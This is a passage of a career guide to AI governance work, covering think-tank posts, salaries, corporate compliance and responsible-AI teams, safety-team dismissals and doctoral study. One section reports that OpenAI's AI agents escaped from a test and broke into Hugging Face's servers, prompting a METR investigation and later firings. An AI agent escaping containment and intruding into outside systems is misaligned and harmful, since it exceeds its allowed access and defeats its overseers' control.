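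Analysts do similar work with more independence. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), where Flynn worked after FHI, was hiring several in the summer of 2026. Applicants need a bachelor's degree, at least two years' experience in research and policy analysis, and some knowledge of a statistical language such as R or Python, according to its *Research Analysts* advert. In a typical week an analyst might add to a dataset, summarise a Washington briefing for colleagues, and write part of a report under a research lead. Analysts also help with grant proposals. Applicants can submit a class paper as their writing sample, so they don't need to have published anything.

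"Associate" is the most confusing title. At IAPS, a Research Associate is the most junior researcher. At RAND, an associate needs a doctorate, a master's degree plus three years' experience, or a bachelor's degree plus five, according to RAND's June 2026 advert, *AI Policy Research Resident, Associate / Specialist*. RAND's associates are responsible for whole parts of a project. They choose the research methods, interview officials and company staff, draft briefs for senior policymakers, and sometimes drop this work to answer an urgent question.

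Fellows propose and lead projects. CSET requires its Research Fellows to have a graduate degree or at least five years' experience, and expects them to supervise analysts, brief policymakers and speak to journalists. It also asks for experience managing a project or team, so analysts who want to become fellows need a chance to lead one. CSET has a Senior Research Analyst level between analyst and fellow. Senior fellows and research leads set a team's priorities and check its reports.

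| Post | Experience required | Salary, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Research assistant, RAND | Technical bachelor's degree, up to one year of research | $50,600–69,500 |
| Research Associate, IAPS | No stated minimum | $60,000–70,000 |
| Research Analyst, CSET | Bachelor's degree and two years | $72,000–80,000 |
| Research Fellow, CSET | Graduate degree or five years | $100,000–120,000 |
| AI policy resident (associate), RAND | PhD, or a lower degree and three to five years | $110,900–152,500 |
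| Research Fellow, GovAI | Substantial research experience | $134,500–170,000 |

Only the first two posts in the table are realistic for someone who has never done research professionally. Student jobs are another way to start, but the three that CSET listed in autumn 2026 were open only to Georgetown master's students, and one was about classifying space debris. Horizon's junior fellows also begin at think tanks.

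Junior posts at American think tanks are the hardest for foreign nationals to get. CSET doesn't sponsor visas for analysts or fellows. RAND sponsors researchers from associate level upwards, but not research assistants or anyone on a fixed-term contract. The fixed-term rule seems to exclude RAND's AI policy residents too, because they have three-year terms, so foreign applicants should ask before applying. IAPS is the easiest of these employers for people without an American visa, because its staff can work remotely from most countries.

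Non-research jobs are sometimes easier to enter. For its *(Senior) Programs Associate* job, IAPS asked for one year of relevant experience at the lower level and three at the higher. The job involves running fellowships and events, and in 2025 it paid between $70,000 and $110,000, at least as much as an IAPS Research Associate earns. In its 2026 adverts for research managers, a talent programme manager and a head of hiring, GovAI offers a more junior version of each job to promising candidates who are not yet ready for the full one. These jobs still provide a salary and colleagues in the field, although someone who wants to write policy papers may find it hard to switch later.

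### The main employers

Open Philanthropy (2019) recommended $55 million over five years for Georgetown University to launch CSET, more than 180 times what the foundation had given Yale for Dafoe's early project. CSET could therefore recruit a full staff from the start, whereas GovAI had five full-time researchers in 2018. CSET's first director was Jason Matheny, who had run the research agency of the US intelligence services and later became president of RAND. In August 2021 a new grant agreement raised CSET's funding to more than $100 million over five years, according to an announcement listed in the EA Forum's *Center for Security and Emerging Technology* entry.

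CSET mostly studies AI as a matter of national security, including China's technology and military uses of AI. Helen Toner, who had been there since the beginning, became interim executive director in September 2025, replacing Dewey Murdick (*Helen Toner Named Interim Executive Director*, 2025). In 2026 CSET started a team on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems) and advertised for analysts and a team leader. People interested in the risks of advanced AI now have a better reason to apply than a few years ago, when CSET focused less on those subjects.

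RAND is much older, but its specialist AI work is recent. It began in 1946 as a research project for the US Army Air Forces and became an independent non-profit two years later. In November 2025, it merged a centre on technology and security policy with one on biological threats to form the Center on AI, Security, and Technology (CAST). The two centres had reached about 75 full-time staff in less than three years, according to RAND's *Associate Director of Operations, CAST* advert. That makes CAST nearly twice the size of GovAI, but the comparison overstates its AI research, because about ten of the 75 do operations and administration and two of its eight research areas are about biology, not AI.

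CAST is also working on "AI analysts", software meant to do the centre's own research faster and on a larger scale. RAND does not say which tasks it will hand over first, but literature reviews and data preparation seem likely, and these make up much of research assistants' current work.

People can also join CAST through its own fellowship, which typically starts at six months and can be extended to three years. RAND requires fellows to live in the United States or Britain and to be eligible for a government security clearance. In December 2025 it was considering applicants only for AI security, technology policy and biosecurity.

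IAPS grew out of the AI governance team at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation with links to effective altruism. In 2024 it was still recruiting through Rethink Priorities, as the *Researcher / Senior Researcher* advert shows. By mid-2025 it was hiring for separate teams on computer chips, international strategy and frontier security, whose managers would each lead three to six researchers. In June 2026 it advertised for a new team on threats to democratic institutions, including the possibility that AI could help a small group seize extreme power. Its *Institutional Resilience Researcher* advert describes work ranging from deciding which outcomes to avoid to drafting laws. Researchers there run their own projects, answer urgent requests from officials and may mentor IAPS's fellows.

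IAPS would hire a Research Associate, Researcher or Senior Researcher for its institutional resilience team, depending on the applicant. This is the most accessible of the specialist research adverts, though beginners would compete with experienced people for the same job. IAPS did not offer the associate level for every team. Its *Frontier Security Researcher/Senior Researcher* advert, also from 2026, started at Researcher, with pay of $71,000 to $100,000.

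General think tanks have added AI staff as officials have asked more questions about the subject. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington defence think tank on Brundage's 2017 list, was hiring at almost every level in July 2025. *Now is a great time to get a career in AI policy*, a round-up of vacancies by Peter Wildeford of IAPS, lists CNAS openings for a fellow or senior fellow, an associate fellow with three to five years' experience, a project coordinator, and two research assistants or associates, one to work on AI risks and the other on chips. All the posts lasted three years, and CNAS would help successful applicants relocate, including foreigners.

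Hiring rounds like the one at CNAS are worth looking for, because a think tank that hires a senior researcher often needs someone to support them. Such rounds can be small, though. CNAS opened two junior research posts for a new initiative, while IAPS can take up to 45 fellows in one round.

Few of these jobs are permanent. RAND's residents, CNAS's staff and GovAI's Research Fellows all have contracts of two or three years, sometimes with a chance of renewal. Donors fund much of this research, often through grants that last only a few years, so institutes unsure of their next grant have good reason to avoid permanent contracts. IAPS offered permanent contracts in its *Researchers / Senior Researchers* listing in August 2025, but most people joining its pilot institutional resilience team will start on one-year contracts.

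### GovAI and its Research Scholars

In 2025, GovAI's spending almost doubled to $11.9 million, its full-time staff rose from about 30 to 40, and its research team grew from 11 to 17. It planned to grow the research team by another 25–50% in 2026, or four to eight people.

The 17 researchers probably include visiting Research Scholars, who stay for one year. GovAI's annual report lists 11 new Scholars, 11 new operations staff and a talent team of four, who together with 17 other researchers and the directors would exceed the total staff of 40. If the 17 do include Scholars, roughly half of GovAI's researchers at any time are on one-year contracts, and the number of longer-term research jobs is smaller than it appears from the growth figures.

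GovAI supported 15 Scholars in 2025 and aimed for 18 to 20 in 2026. They earn £75,000–95,000 in London or $100,000–150,000 in Washington, according to GovAI's *Research Scholar* advert. Each usually meets a supervisor every week or two, and also has a second mentor and help from a research manager. Scholars choose their own work, which may include writing papers, advising officials, organising meetings or starting an organisation. GovAI says some of its most successful Scholars have spent most of their time on practical projects.

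Amelia Michael, one of the 2025 Scholars, compared the cost of building and running a large data centre in the United States and in the United Arab Emirates. American companies were considering the Emirates, and policymakers wanted to know whether data centres cost less there. Michael found that total costs were similar, which suggests that subsidies, business opportunities or fear of delays in the United States explained the companies' interest. She treated the estimates as provisional because nobody had yet built a data centre of that size in the Emirates. A three-month fellow could attempt a similar question, but would have much less time to find the cost data and discuss the result with officials.

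Some Scholars spend part of the year on secondment, working for another organisation while they keep their place at GovAI. In 2025 GovAI sent more staff on secondment than before, some part-time and others full-time. Hosts included the British government's science and technology department and the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, where two people joined the strategic foresight unit. A secondment lets a researcher learn how an office makes decisions without first getting a permanent civil service job, and lets managers there see whether they want to hire the person.

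A visiting year is a middle step between a three-month fellowship and a longer-term job. GovAI expects a Research Fellow, its longer-term post, to have substantial research experience, develop a research agenda and supervise junior staff. Few people can show all of that after a fellowship, which leaves time for only one project. A year is long enough to complete several projects and become known for a subject, and for GovAI to judge someone's work before offering them a two-year post.

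In 2025 Sophie Williams was the first author of two GovAI papers, one on how AI companies judge their own risks against those of competitors and the other on regulating firms that modify existing models. GovAI moved her from Scholar to Research Fellow that year. It offered the same move to Matthew van der Merwe and to John Halstead, who now leads the team that studies how people might use AI to cause serious harm. Halstead already had long experience of this work and of running research teams, so Scholar posts aren't only for people early in their careers.

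Three such offers in a year, in a programme of about 15 people, suggest that perhaps one Scholar in five stays on. In 2025 former Scholars took jobs at the UK's AI Security Institute, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and Microsoft. GovAI gives a placement rate for fellows but not for Scholars, so it is unclear how many Scholars were still looking for work when their year ended.

The main drawback of the Scholar post is that GovAI does not renew the contract. Scholars can apply for a Research Fellow post, but otherwise have to find a new job while still finishing their research. Research Fellows mainly gain a longer contract, since their pay is only slightly higher. According to Wildeford, Scholars in London earned £75,000–95,000 in 2025 and Research Fellows £80,000–100,000.

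It is also difficult to become a Scholar straight from a course. GovAI has no degree requirement, but it looks for some familiarity with AI governance, expertise in a relevant subject and evidence of excellent work. Most of the promising applicants have a graduate degree or relevant professional experience. One application covers both the Scholar and Research Fellow posts. Applicants then go through much the same stages as those for the three-month fellowship, sometimes with a second paid work test. Research Fellow applicants may also have to set out a research agenda for their first two years. GovAI can sponsor visas for Scholars in Britain, but does so in the United States only in exceptional cases.

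Other institutes offer similar posts. The Institute for Law & AI has a one-year position for people interested in American or EU law, and refers anyone who wants a longer job to its other vacancies, according to its *Research Scholar 2026* advert. GovAI also now has a one-year Entrepreneur-in-Residence post for people who want to start an organisation, with a salary and $150,000 in seed funding from partner funders. It would suit someone who has found a problem that no existing employer works on.

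### What employers wanted in 2023 and what they advertise for now

Sam Clarke's 2023 study was an early attempt to ask these employers what they wanted. Clarke held semi-structured interviews, which cover set topics but leave room for follow-up questions, with people hiring at research organisations, think tanks and AI companies. Two other people discussed technical work. Clarke described the number of interviewees as small but did not give it, so readers cannot tell from the findings how common any need was. Garfinkel, the director of GovAI, one of these employers, also advised on the research. The results are best read as the views of a small, well-connected group.

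Research employers valued skill in developing policy proposals, deep knowledge of one or two subjects, clear writing, comfort with numbers and the ability to learn quickly. They wanted researchers to explain how they reached a conclusion and how confident they were in it. Think tanks also needed people who could write a decision memo at short notice when a political opportunity arose.

Clarke also asked interviewees where junior researchers fell short. Some thought beginners spent too much effort learning which organisation was working on what, which is easy to pick up later, and knew too little about how governments make decisions, how companies train AI systems or how countries had regulated earlier technologies. Some beginners wrote poorly, and others struggled to break a large question into parts they could answer. Clarke warned that this evidence was anecdotal, but the advice is easy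 to follow. A student who spends a month learning how the United States came to regulate cybersecurity will be able to discuss a subject in interviews that most other applicants can't.

Employers still list most of these preferences in their job adverts. IAPS wants people who can master an unfamiliar subject fast and write quickly and clearly. RAND wants concise documents on short deadlines, and proposals that would work under real political constraints. Rethink Priorities was hiring for four subjects in 2023, and three of them (chips, China and American regulation) remain central at IAPS and RAND.

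Think tanks now advertise for more specific expertise, however. IAPS lists constitutional, administrative, national security and antitrust law for its institutional resilience team, along with knowledge of how democracies decline. GovAI expects much of its work on company safety in 2026 to concern compliance with new laws in California, New York and the EU, which did not exist or were not in force when Clarke wrote.

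Employers also care more about which government an applicant understands. One reader of Clarke's study pointed out that someone highly qualified for policy work in Britain could be badly underqualified for it in the United States, India or China. RAND now lists familiarity with American policymaking as a preferred qualification for its AI policy residents, and GovAI prefers that Scholars who study a particular government live near its capital. If two internships are of similar quality, the one in the country where the applicant hopes to work is probably the better choice.

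## Policy, ethics and compliance jobs in companies

Companies hire for AI governance because they need to sell products and comply with laws, so the work is more practical than at a think tank. Four quite different jobs have similar names: compliance, public policy, frontier policy and safeguards, and responsible AI. Beginners have the best chance in compliance, though these jobs are rarely advertised as "AI governance".

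### Compliance in ordinary firms

A large firm may assess the risks of its AI projects in several stages. At Boston Consulting Group, a case study in the *AI Governance Profession Report 2025*, consultants enter every project in a risk management tool before it starts for a first risk assessment. If the project goes ahead, specialists examine its legal, security, data protection and other risks, and record the safeguards it needs. The company treats any project that may involve children as high-risk, and a council of senior executives reviews all such projects.

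Firms mostly give this work to people they already employ. When the IAPP asked which departments had taken on or would take on extra responsibility for AI governance, 57% of organisations named privacy, 55% legal, 53% security and 52% IT, but only 35% named ethics. According to the *AI Governance Profession Report 2025*, the department in charge most often reports to the general counsel or head of legal (23%), followed by the chief executive (17%).

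Of the organisations surveyed, 98% expected to need more people for AI governance over the following year, but only 8% were recruiting AI governance professionals. Among those with AI governance budgets above $5 million, 38% were recruiting. Jobs with "AI governance" in the title are therefore probably easier to find at very large firms. The survey dates from spring 2024, before most of the EU AI Act applied, and the share recruiting may have risen since.

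The more common route is to join a privacy or compliance team and take on AI work there. Yener, Hassan and Bashir (2026), in *Who Governs Data in the AI Era*, collected 1,143 American privacy job adverts from LinkedIn and Indeed between June and August 2025 and used software to count what employers asked for. Only 68 job titles included "AI", but 51% of the adverts mentioned it. The 51% figure probably overstates how many of the jobs involve AI governance, since a technology company may mention AI only to describe itself. Still, some titles, such as "Global Privacy Counsel, AI Governance", show employers adding AI to an existing job.

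About 29% of the adverts specified one to three years of experience, 35% specified four to six, and 18% gave no figure. New graduates will therefore find some openings, especially as privacy analysts, specialists or coordinators. Nearly three-quarters of the adverts required a degree, and those that named a subject most often named computer science or a related field. Healthcare privacy jobs made up 18% of the sample, so a hospital or health insurer is a realistic first employer. American applicants would benefit from learning HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, which 525 adverts mentioned, and the EU's data protection law, which 594 mentioned.

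These teams may not be growing, however. ISACA, an association for IT auditors and security staff, surveyed more than 1,800 privacy professionals for its *State of Privacy 2026* report and found that the median privacy team had five people, down from eight a year earlier. Some of that drop could be due to a change in who answered the survey. If the drop is real, firms are adding AI to the duties of fewer people, and beginners will have fewer colleagues with time to train them.

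These jobs pay well by the standards of think tanks. For the IAPP's *Salary and Jobs Report 2025-26*, Kanthasamy and Jones (2025) surveyed more than 1,600 people in over 60 countries in March and April 2025. Median pay was $123,000 for people who worked only on privacy, $151,800 for those who worked only on AI governance and $169,700 for those who did both. In technology companies, the median was $205,000 for legal and compliance roles and $221,000 for technical AI governance roles. These figures are for people already established in the profession, and pay varies greatly by location, with typical base pay of $190,000 in North America and $112,000 in Europe.

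The IAPP also runs the best-known certificate in the field, the Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional (AIGP). The IAPP's summary of its salary survey reports that people who hold it earn 26% more than people with no certificates. The exam itself may not raise pay by that much, because senior staff and Americans earn more anyway and may be more likely to have an employer who pays for exams. Kanthasamy and Jones caution that their certificate figures do not prove cause and effect. The IAPP also has an interest in the result, since it sells the certificate. At least 77% of the people it surveyed held one of its qualifications.

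In a sample of privacy job adverts, Yener and colleagues found only 16 mentions of the AIGP, against 373 of the CIPP, the IAPP's older privacy certificate. However, the AIGP was still new in 2025, and the sample will miss some jobs that are purely about AI. Heather Domin, who runs responsible AI at the technology firm HCLTech, said in the IAPP's 2025 report that the AIGP stands out in recruiting, whatever the applicant's background. A beginner applying to American privacy teams would probably gain more from the CIPP, and could take the AIGP later if an employer will pay for it.

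### Public policy teams

A public policy employee at an AI company follows bills, meets officials and legislators' aides, writes responses to government consultations, and tells colleagues what a proposed law would require of them. Suppose a state legislature is considering a rule that developers must report serious accidents within 72 hours. The public policy team would ask engineers whether that is possible, decide with the lawyers whether to support the bill, and then try to persuade its sponsor to change the parts the company dislikes.

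Companies hire for this job largely based on whom applicants know and how well they understand a particular government. Most hires come from legislatures, ministries, regulators, lobbying firms or trade associations. New graduates lack these connections, so a few years in a congressional office or government department is a better start than applying directly. There are exceptions, such as O'Keefe, but he was already well connected when he joined OpenAI in 2019, and the company was far smaller then.

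The main drawback is that the employee speaks for the company. Someone on an AI developer's public policy team may have to meet the people writing a law that would hurt developers and argue against it, even if they privately support it, while a researcher at a think tank can publish an argument for the same law.

### Frontier policy and safeguards

Developers of the most capable models write their own rules on which dangerous abilities to test for and what to do if a model has them. Frontier policy staff draft these rules and assess whether a new model complies with them. Safeguards staff enforce limits on how people use the models, for example by detecting users trying to get help with a weapon. Adverts may call any of this work "policy", so applicants should check whether the job involves safety rules, users' conduct or governments.

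OpenAI's Preparedness team shows what the work involves and how quickly it can change. The company set up the team in late 2023 to track catastrophic risks from its models, including the risk that they could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The team worked under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. In July 2024 OpenAI moved the team's first head, the MIT professor Aleksander Mądry, to research on AI reasoning. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, had stepped down by April 2025 and announced that he had become an "intern" on a healthcare team. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* describes his departure as part of a wider loss of safety staff.

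OpenAI described the change to its preparedness work as a reorganisation. A spokesperson told Obsolete that several teams now shared the work, including those for evaluations and safety mitigations, and that a Safety Advisory Group oversaw it. The group's leaders serve one-year terms, which OpenAI said would balance experience with fresh views. Applicants may therefore find jobs writing or applying safety rules in an evaluations team, under titles that don't mention governance.

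Most people in these teams have a technical background or expertise in a particular danger, such as biological weapons or hacking. Beginners sometimes get in. Tejal Patwardhan, who graduated from Harvard in 2020, was running the Preparedness team day to day by summer 2024. Former research fellows, including some from GovAI, have also joined AI companies. But these are individual successes at companies that receive a great many applications, so they are weak evidence of an average applicant's chances.

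### Responsible-AI staff

Responsible-AI work is the longest established and most studied kind of AI governance job in technology companies. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies, published between 2019 and August 2025, of people who do this work. They include software engineers and data scientists who test models, designers who study how users understand a product, ethics specialists and policy analysts. The tasks that come up most often are testing for unfairness, making a model's decisions easier to explain, and documenting how a system was built and what went wrong with it.

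Testing for unfairness is hard because there are several ways to measure it, which can give different results. Suppose a recruitment tool shortlists 30 of 100 men and 18 of 100 women. A test of disparate impact compares these two rates, and women do much worse (18% against 30%). Now suppose that 50 of the men and 30 of the women were qualified, and the tool shortlisted only qualified people. A test of equal opportunity compares the rates among qualified applicants, which are 60% for both sexes, so the tool passes. Someone has to decide which test suits the product and explain the choice to managers.

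Many people in the job can't do this well. Deng and colleagues cite studies from 2021 to 2025 in which practitioners who wanted to use fairness software did not understand the difference between measures like these. Lawyers, ethicists and designers struggled to turn a principle into instructions that an engineer could follow. Applicants who understand the measures and can write such instructions are still unusual. A good way to show both skills is to audit a public dataset or model and write up the result for a reader who doesn't program.

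### What ethics staff told researchers, 2019 to 2022

Three interview studies show how these jobs began and why many people found them frustrating. All three used small samples of volunteers, mostly from large companies with a strong American presence, so the studies can explain how problems arose but not how common those problems were.

For *Owning Ethics*, Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019) interviewed 17 people who had taken on responsibility for ethics at established technology companies, and did fieldwork that included meetings of ethics staff. All the interviewees worked, or had worked, at a company with more than 1,000 employees and a large presence in California. Most had strong technical backgrounds and led teams or held senior posts. Public scandals, such as Cambridge Analytica's use of Facebook data, had prompted companies to create the jobs, but it was unclear where in the company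 those jobs belonged. Ethics staff debated whether to report to a chief technical officer or to someone who dealt with the outside world, such as the chief legal counsel. They also struggled to get any measure of ethics into the annual reviews that decided colleagues' pay and promotion.

Later that year, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, interviewed 26 people from 19 organisations. They recruited through recommendations and left out anyone who did only research. Eleven interviewees did responsible-AI work as volunteers on top of their official jobs, and some of them had trouble getting any credit for it in performance reviews. In several companies, managers created a full-time team only after volunteers had found possible bias in a model about to go into use.

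Of the 15 people with official responsible-AI roles in 2019, eight had come from outside the company and seven had moved from another job inside it. Four of those seven had been project managers, two researchers and one a lawyer. The interviewees had been with their organisations for more than five years on average. Taking an ordinary job at a technology company and moving across is probably still a good route, because a product manager, for example, already knows how the company makes decisions and whom to ask for help.

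In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues examined why good intentions so often failed. They contacted more than 150 people and interviewed 25, four of whom worked in machine learning without a focus on ethics. Many others declined, some because they had signed non-disclosure agreements. The researchers also spent about 40 hours at talks, conferences and webinars in 2022. Twenty-four of the 25 interviewees had graduate degrees, and several had first done the work as doctoral students, which suggests that an internship during a PhD was one way into the field.

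Colleagues were usually friendly to the ethics staff, but problems arose when their advice threatened to delay a product. Managers set launch dates, and teams often asked for an ethics review only after they had trained the model, when it was too late to change much. Companies also judged teams by numbers such as revenue and monthly users. Engineers who received a fairness tool wanted to know the pass mark, but often there wasn't one. Frequent reorganisations made things worse. One doctoral intern had three bosses in three months and could not find out which projects others had already tried.

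Ethics staff learned to work around these obstacles. One interviewee rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams and instead offered to help them improve their product. Another made a point of finding out who had the most influence in a team before presenting results. People who dislike office politics would probably be unhappy in this job, even if they are good at the analysis.

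The work has become more formal since then. Deng and colleagues report that before 2022 companies typically relied on individual enthusiasts, while studies from 2023 onwards describe dedicated posts, established procedures for fairness testing and, in some companies, performance targets for documentation. In one study they review, 26 people interviewed in 2020 and again in 2023 thought that others in the industry had come to take AI ethics more seriously. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) also finds that companies now formally assign this work to many employees, but that leaders still push back when staff ask for more responsible products.

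Money and staff have not kept up. More than 120 of the 161 studies mention that companies give responsible AI a lower priority than building and releasing systems. Teams are severely understaffed, many staff burn out, and job security is especially poor in policy and user-facing roles. These problems are worse at start-ups than at large companies, because start-ups are trying to survive and rarely have anyone dedicated to responsible AI. Five of the nine people who wrote the review work at Microsoft Research, so the criticism comes partly from inside the industry. The studies end in August 2025 and only nine included participants from Asia, so the review is a weaker guide to 2026 and to Chinese companies.

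### Team cuts and dismissals

Google's dispute with Timnit Gebru made the risks of these jobs widely known, and several of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed brought it up. Gebru, a computer scientist, co-led Google's ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell. In late 2020 Google asked Gebru to withdraw a paper on the dangers of large language models or remove the names of its Google authors. Gebru set conditions, including being told who had objected, and said she would agree a date to leave if Google didn't meet them. Google replied that it accepted her resignation with immediate effect.

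Gebru says that Google fired her. Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, said the paper ignored relevant research and had arrived too late for proper review. Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021 for moving confidential files out of the company, which it called a breach of its security rules. Mitchell had publicly criticised Google's treatment of Gebru and had reportedly searched her own work email for evidence of discrimination against Gebru.

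The cuts of 2022 and 2023 eliminated whole teams. Meta broke up its Responsible Innovation team in September 2022 and said that the work would continue elsewhere in the company. Two months later, after Elon Musk bought Twitter, the company disbanded its machine learning ethics team, led by Rumman Chowdhury, who had worked with Rakova on the 2019 interviews. Musk said that Twitter had to cut staff because it was losing more than $4 million a day. In March 2023 Microsoft laid off the last seven members of its ethics and society team, which had had about 30 people in 2020. Microsoft said that it still had a central Office of Responsible AI and had added people working on responsible AI to its product teams.

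Microsoft and Meta reasonably wanted this work done close to products. The people Ali and colleagues interviewed also said their advice was most useful when they joined a project early. But an ethics specialist on a product team answers to a manager whose own targets depend on launching on time. Outsiders also find it much harder to count specialists spread across dozens of teams, so they cannot easily check a company's claim that it has more of them than before.

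OpenAI has closed several safety teams. In May 2024 it disbanded its Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more intelligent than people. In October 2024 it closed the AGI Readiness team, which advised on how prepared the company and the world were for very powerful AI. The team's head, Miles Brundage, had recommended OpenAI's policy work to newcomers in a 2017 guide. He had decided to leave, saying that he wanted more freedom to publish and that it is hard to be impartial about an organisation from inside it. OpenAI said it supported his decision, and reassigned the rest of the team.

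OpenAI also fired two researchers who had worked on Superalignment, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Aschenbrenner later said the supposed leak was a safety planning document that he had checked for sensitive details before showing it to three outside researchers.

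A similar dispute began in October 2026, when OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. In July OpenAI had revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate, and Korbak was its main technical contact. In The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak says he was told verbally that he was being fired for how he had communicated with METR, and that he received no details and nothing in writing. He pointed out that talking to METR was his job. Balesni understood that the company was accusing him of leaking its intellectual property, and denied it. All three feared that their former colleagues would now be afraid to speak up.

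OpenAI replied that an investigation had found clear violations of its rules on sensitive information. In its statement, printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company also alleged a breach of trust that went beyond anything in the researchers' letter, but did not describe it. The company said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. According to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, it also said it could not do its work "without a high degree of trust".

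Outsiders cannot settle who is right, because OpenAI has not published its evidence and the researchers can only infer its motives. All three had criticised the industry or the company in public. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, quotes an earlier post in which Korbak wrote that he was very happy to be allowed to say "I'm quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does". So OpenAI had tolerated open criticism for some time, which gives its account some support. But it dismissed three prominent safety researchers at once, shortly after METR's investigation embarrassed it, and Mowshowitz reports that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers.

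Korbak worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to stop working with METR, but in November the company announced agreements with four outside assessors, including METR. The practical lesson is that anyone whose job involves sharing information with outside evaluators should get written instructions on what they may share, and written approval for anything doubtful, because a company can later treat ordinary cooperation as a leak.

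### Can someone be independent inside a company?

Critics argue that a company cannot pay someone to judge it fairly. Metcalf and colleagues think that most ethics staff are sincere, but argue that the public expects them to question how technology companies make money and measure success, while they have to work with the company's own methods. Concerns that fit a checklist or a product review get attention, but staff have nowhere to ask whether the company should be building the product at all. Over time they may stop asking, even if nobody tells them to. Several people told Ali and colleagues about products for which the right solution was not to use AI, which is awkward to recommend when the team's purpose is to improve AI products.

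Working at a company also limits what people can say in public. Brundage cited this when he left OpenAI, and a non-disclosure agreement can stop people from talking about a former employer. Readers may discount what company staff write, even when it is correct.

The case for working inside a company is that companies decide what to build, test and release, often before any official hears about it. An outside researcher can recommend a test, but an employee can run it on an unreleased model and tell the people responsible that the model failed. Outside investigators also depend on employees. For example, METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in needed someone at OpenAI who understood the systems and would answer questions. Working elsewhere doesn't guarantee independence either, since think tanks rely on a few donors, and OpenAI can redact confidential information from its new assessors'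 reports.

Both arguments are partly right, but a particular job is better judged by how much authority it carries. When Rakova and colleagues discussed their early findings at a workshop, participants recommended giving people at every level of a company the power to veto a project. Few employers will offer that, but applicants can ask in an interview whether the team has ever delayed a launch, who can overrule the team, and what staff may say to outside evaluators. If nobody can give an example of the team changing a decision, the job is probably more about the company's reputation than its products.

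Beginners should be especially careful because they have the least protection. One man who had started his company's AI ethics work told Ali and colleagues that he left because he expected to have to become a whistleblower one day, with no safeguards. In his view, companies make people who are too junior tell teams to cancel their launches. A well-known researcher who loses a job in such a dispute will probably find another quickly. Someone in their first year may be left with only a short job on their CV that they have agreed not to explain.

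## Doctoral study and dissertations

Doctoral students can publish criticism of AI companies that a company's own staff would have to clear with a manager first. They also get several years to work on one question, a supervisor who reads their drafts, and a qualification that governments, universities and think tanks recognise. But they spend those years on a low income, and the subject may have changed a lot by the time they finish.

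A British doctorate usually takes three to four years, often after a one-year master's degree. An American one usually takes five or six because it begins with about two years of courses, though many students start straight after a bachelor's degree. The British government's main research funder, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), set a minimum stipend of £20,780 for 2025–26. That is about £400 a week, normally tax-free, compared with the £1,000 a week GovAI pays its three-month fellows. American stipends vary more between universities. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, pays $40,000 a year through its *US-China AI Governance PhD Fellowships*, which is a fair guide to the stipend at a well-funded place.

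A new graduate who starts a doctorate gives up little pay at first, since a research assistant at RAND starts on about $50,600. The loss grows later, because RAND and CSET both accept five years' experience in place of a graduate degree for much better-paid research posts. Someone who finds relevant work at 22 can therefore reach these posts about as soon as someone who starts a doctorate at that age, and with more savings.

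Junior research posts are so scarce that few people find relevant work at 22, but universities admit new doctoral students every year and pay many of them. For someone who cannot get a junior post, a funded doctorate may be the easiest way to be paid to study AI governance.

### Jade Leung on who will govern AI

Jade Leung earned a degree in civil engineering and in 2016 won a Rhodes Scholarship for postgraduate study at Oxford, according to MDWiki's *Jade Leung (engineer)*. In her DPhil (Oxford's PhD) thesis in international relations, she examined whether governments, companies or researchers would end up controlling AI.

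In *Who will govern artificial intelligence?* (2019), Leung treated AI as a "strategic general purpose technology", meaning one with uses across the economy and great importance to national security. She argued that the politics of such technologies follow a pattern. Her model describes the goals, resources and constraints of the state, firms and researchers, and how they cooperate and clash as the technology matures. She tested it on aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography in the United States. In the 1990s, for example, American companies wanted to sell strong encryption abroad and academics wanted to publish it, while the government restricted its export as if it were a weapon.

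Leung found that the model fitted much of this history, and used it to predict that legislation would constrain AI companies more and that governments would press them to serve national security. Leung also expected the state to tighten its control through tools such as export controls, and researchers to lose political influence, although staff protests at technology companies at the time suggested the opposite.

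Most of this has held up well. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) reports that by May 2026 the White House was considering a plan for intelligence and cybersecurity officials to oversee a review of new models before release. The prediction about export controls was not especially bold, because the US Commerce Department had already asked for comments in 2018 on whether to control exports of AI. The prediction about researchers is harder to judge, since many of them now work for the companies whose power Leung was describing.

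Leung held a senior post at GovAI while she was still a doctoral student, and helped to lead it as head of research and partnerships. She worked on governance and policy at OpenAI from 2021 to 2023, according to National Technology's *UK government appoints former OpenAI executive as new AI adviser*. She then helped to set up what is now the UK's AI Security Institute, where she became chief technology officer. In August 2025 she also became the Prime Minister's adviser on AI. She gave up both full-time posts at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons and became the institute's vice-chair, as the Cabinet Office announced in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

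### Miles Brundage on responsible governance

Brundage came to AI governance from energy policy. While he was working in that field in Washington, a friend pointed him to a programme at Arizona State University on the social side of science and technology. He studied solar power and biofuels there and took a few AI classes on the side, according to ASU News' *ASU student explores new frontiers of artificial intelligence, responsible innovation through collaboration* (2017). FHI offered him a fellowship just after he defended his dissertation proposal, so he wrote much of the thesis in Oxford.

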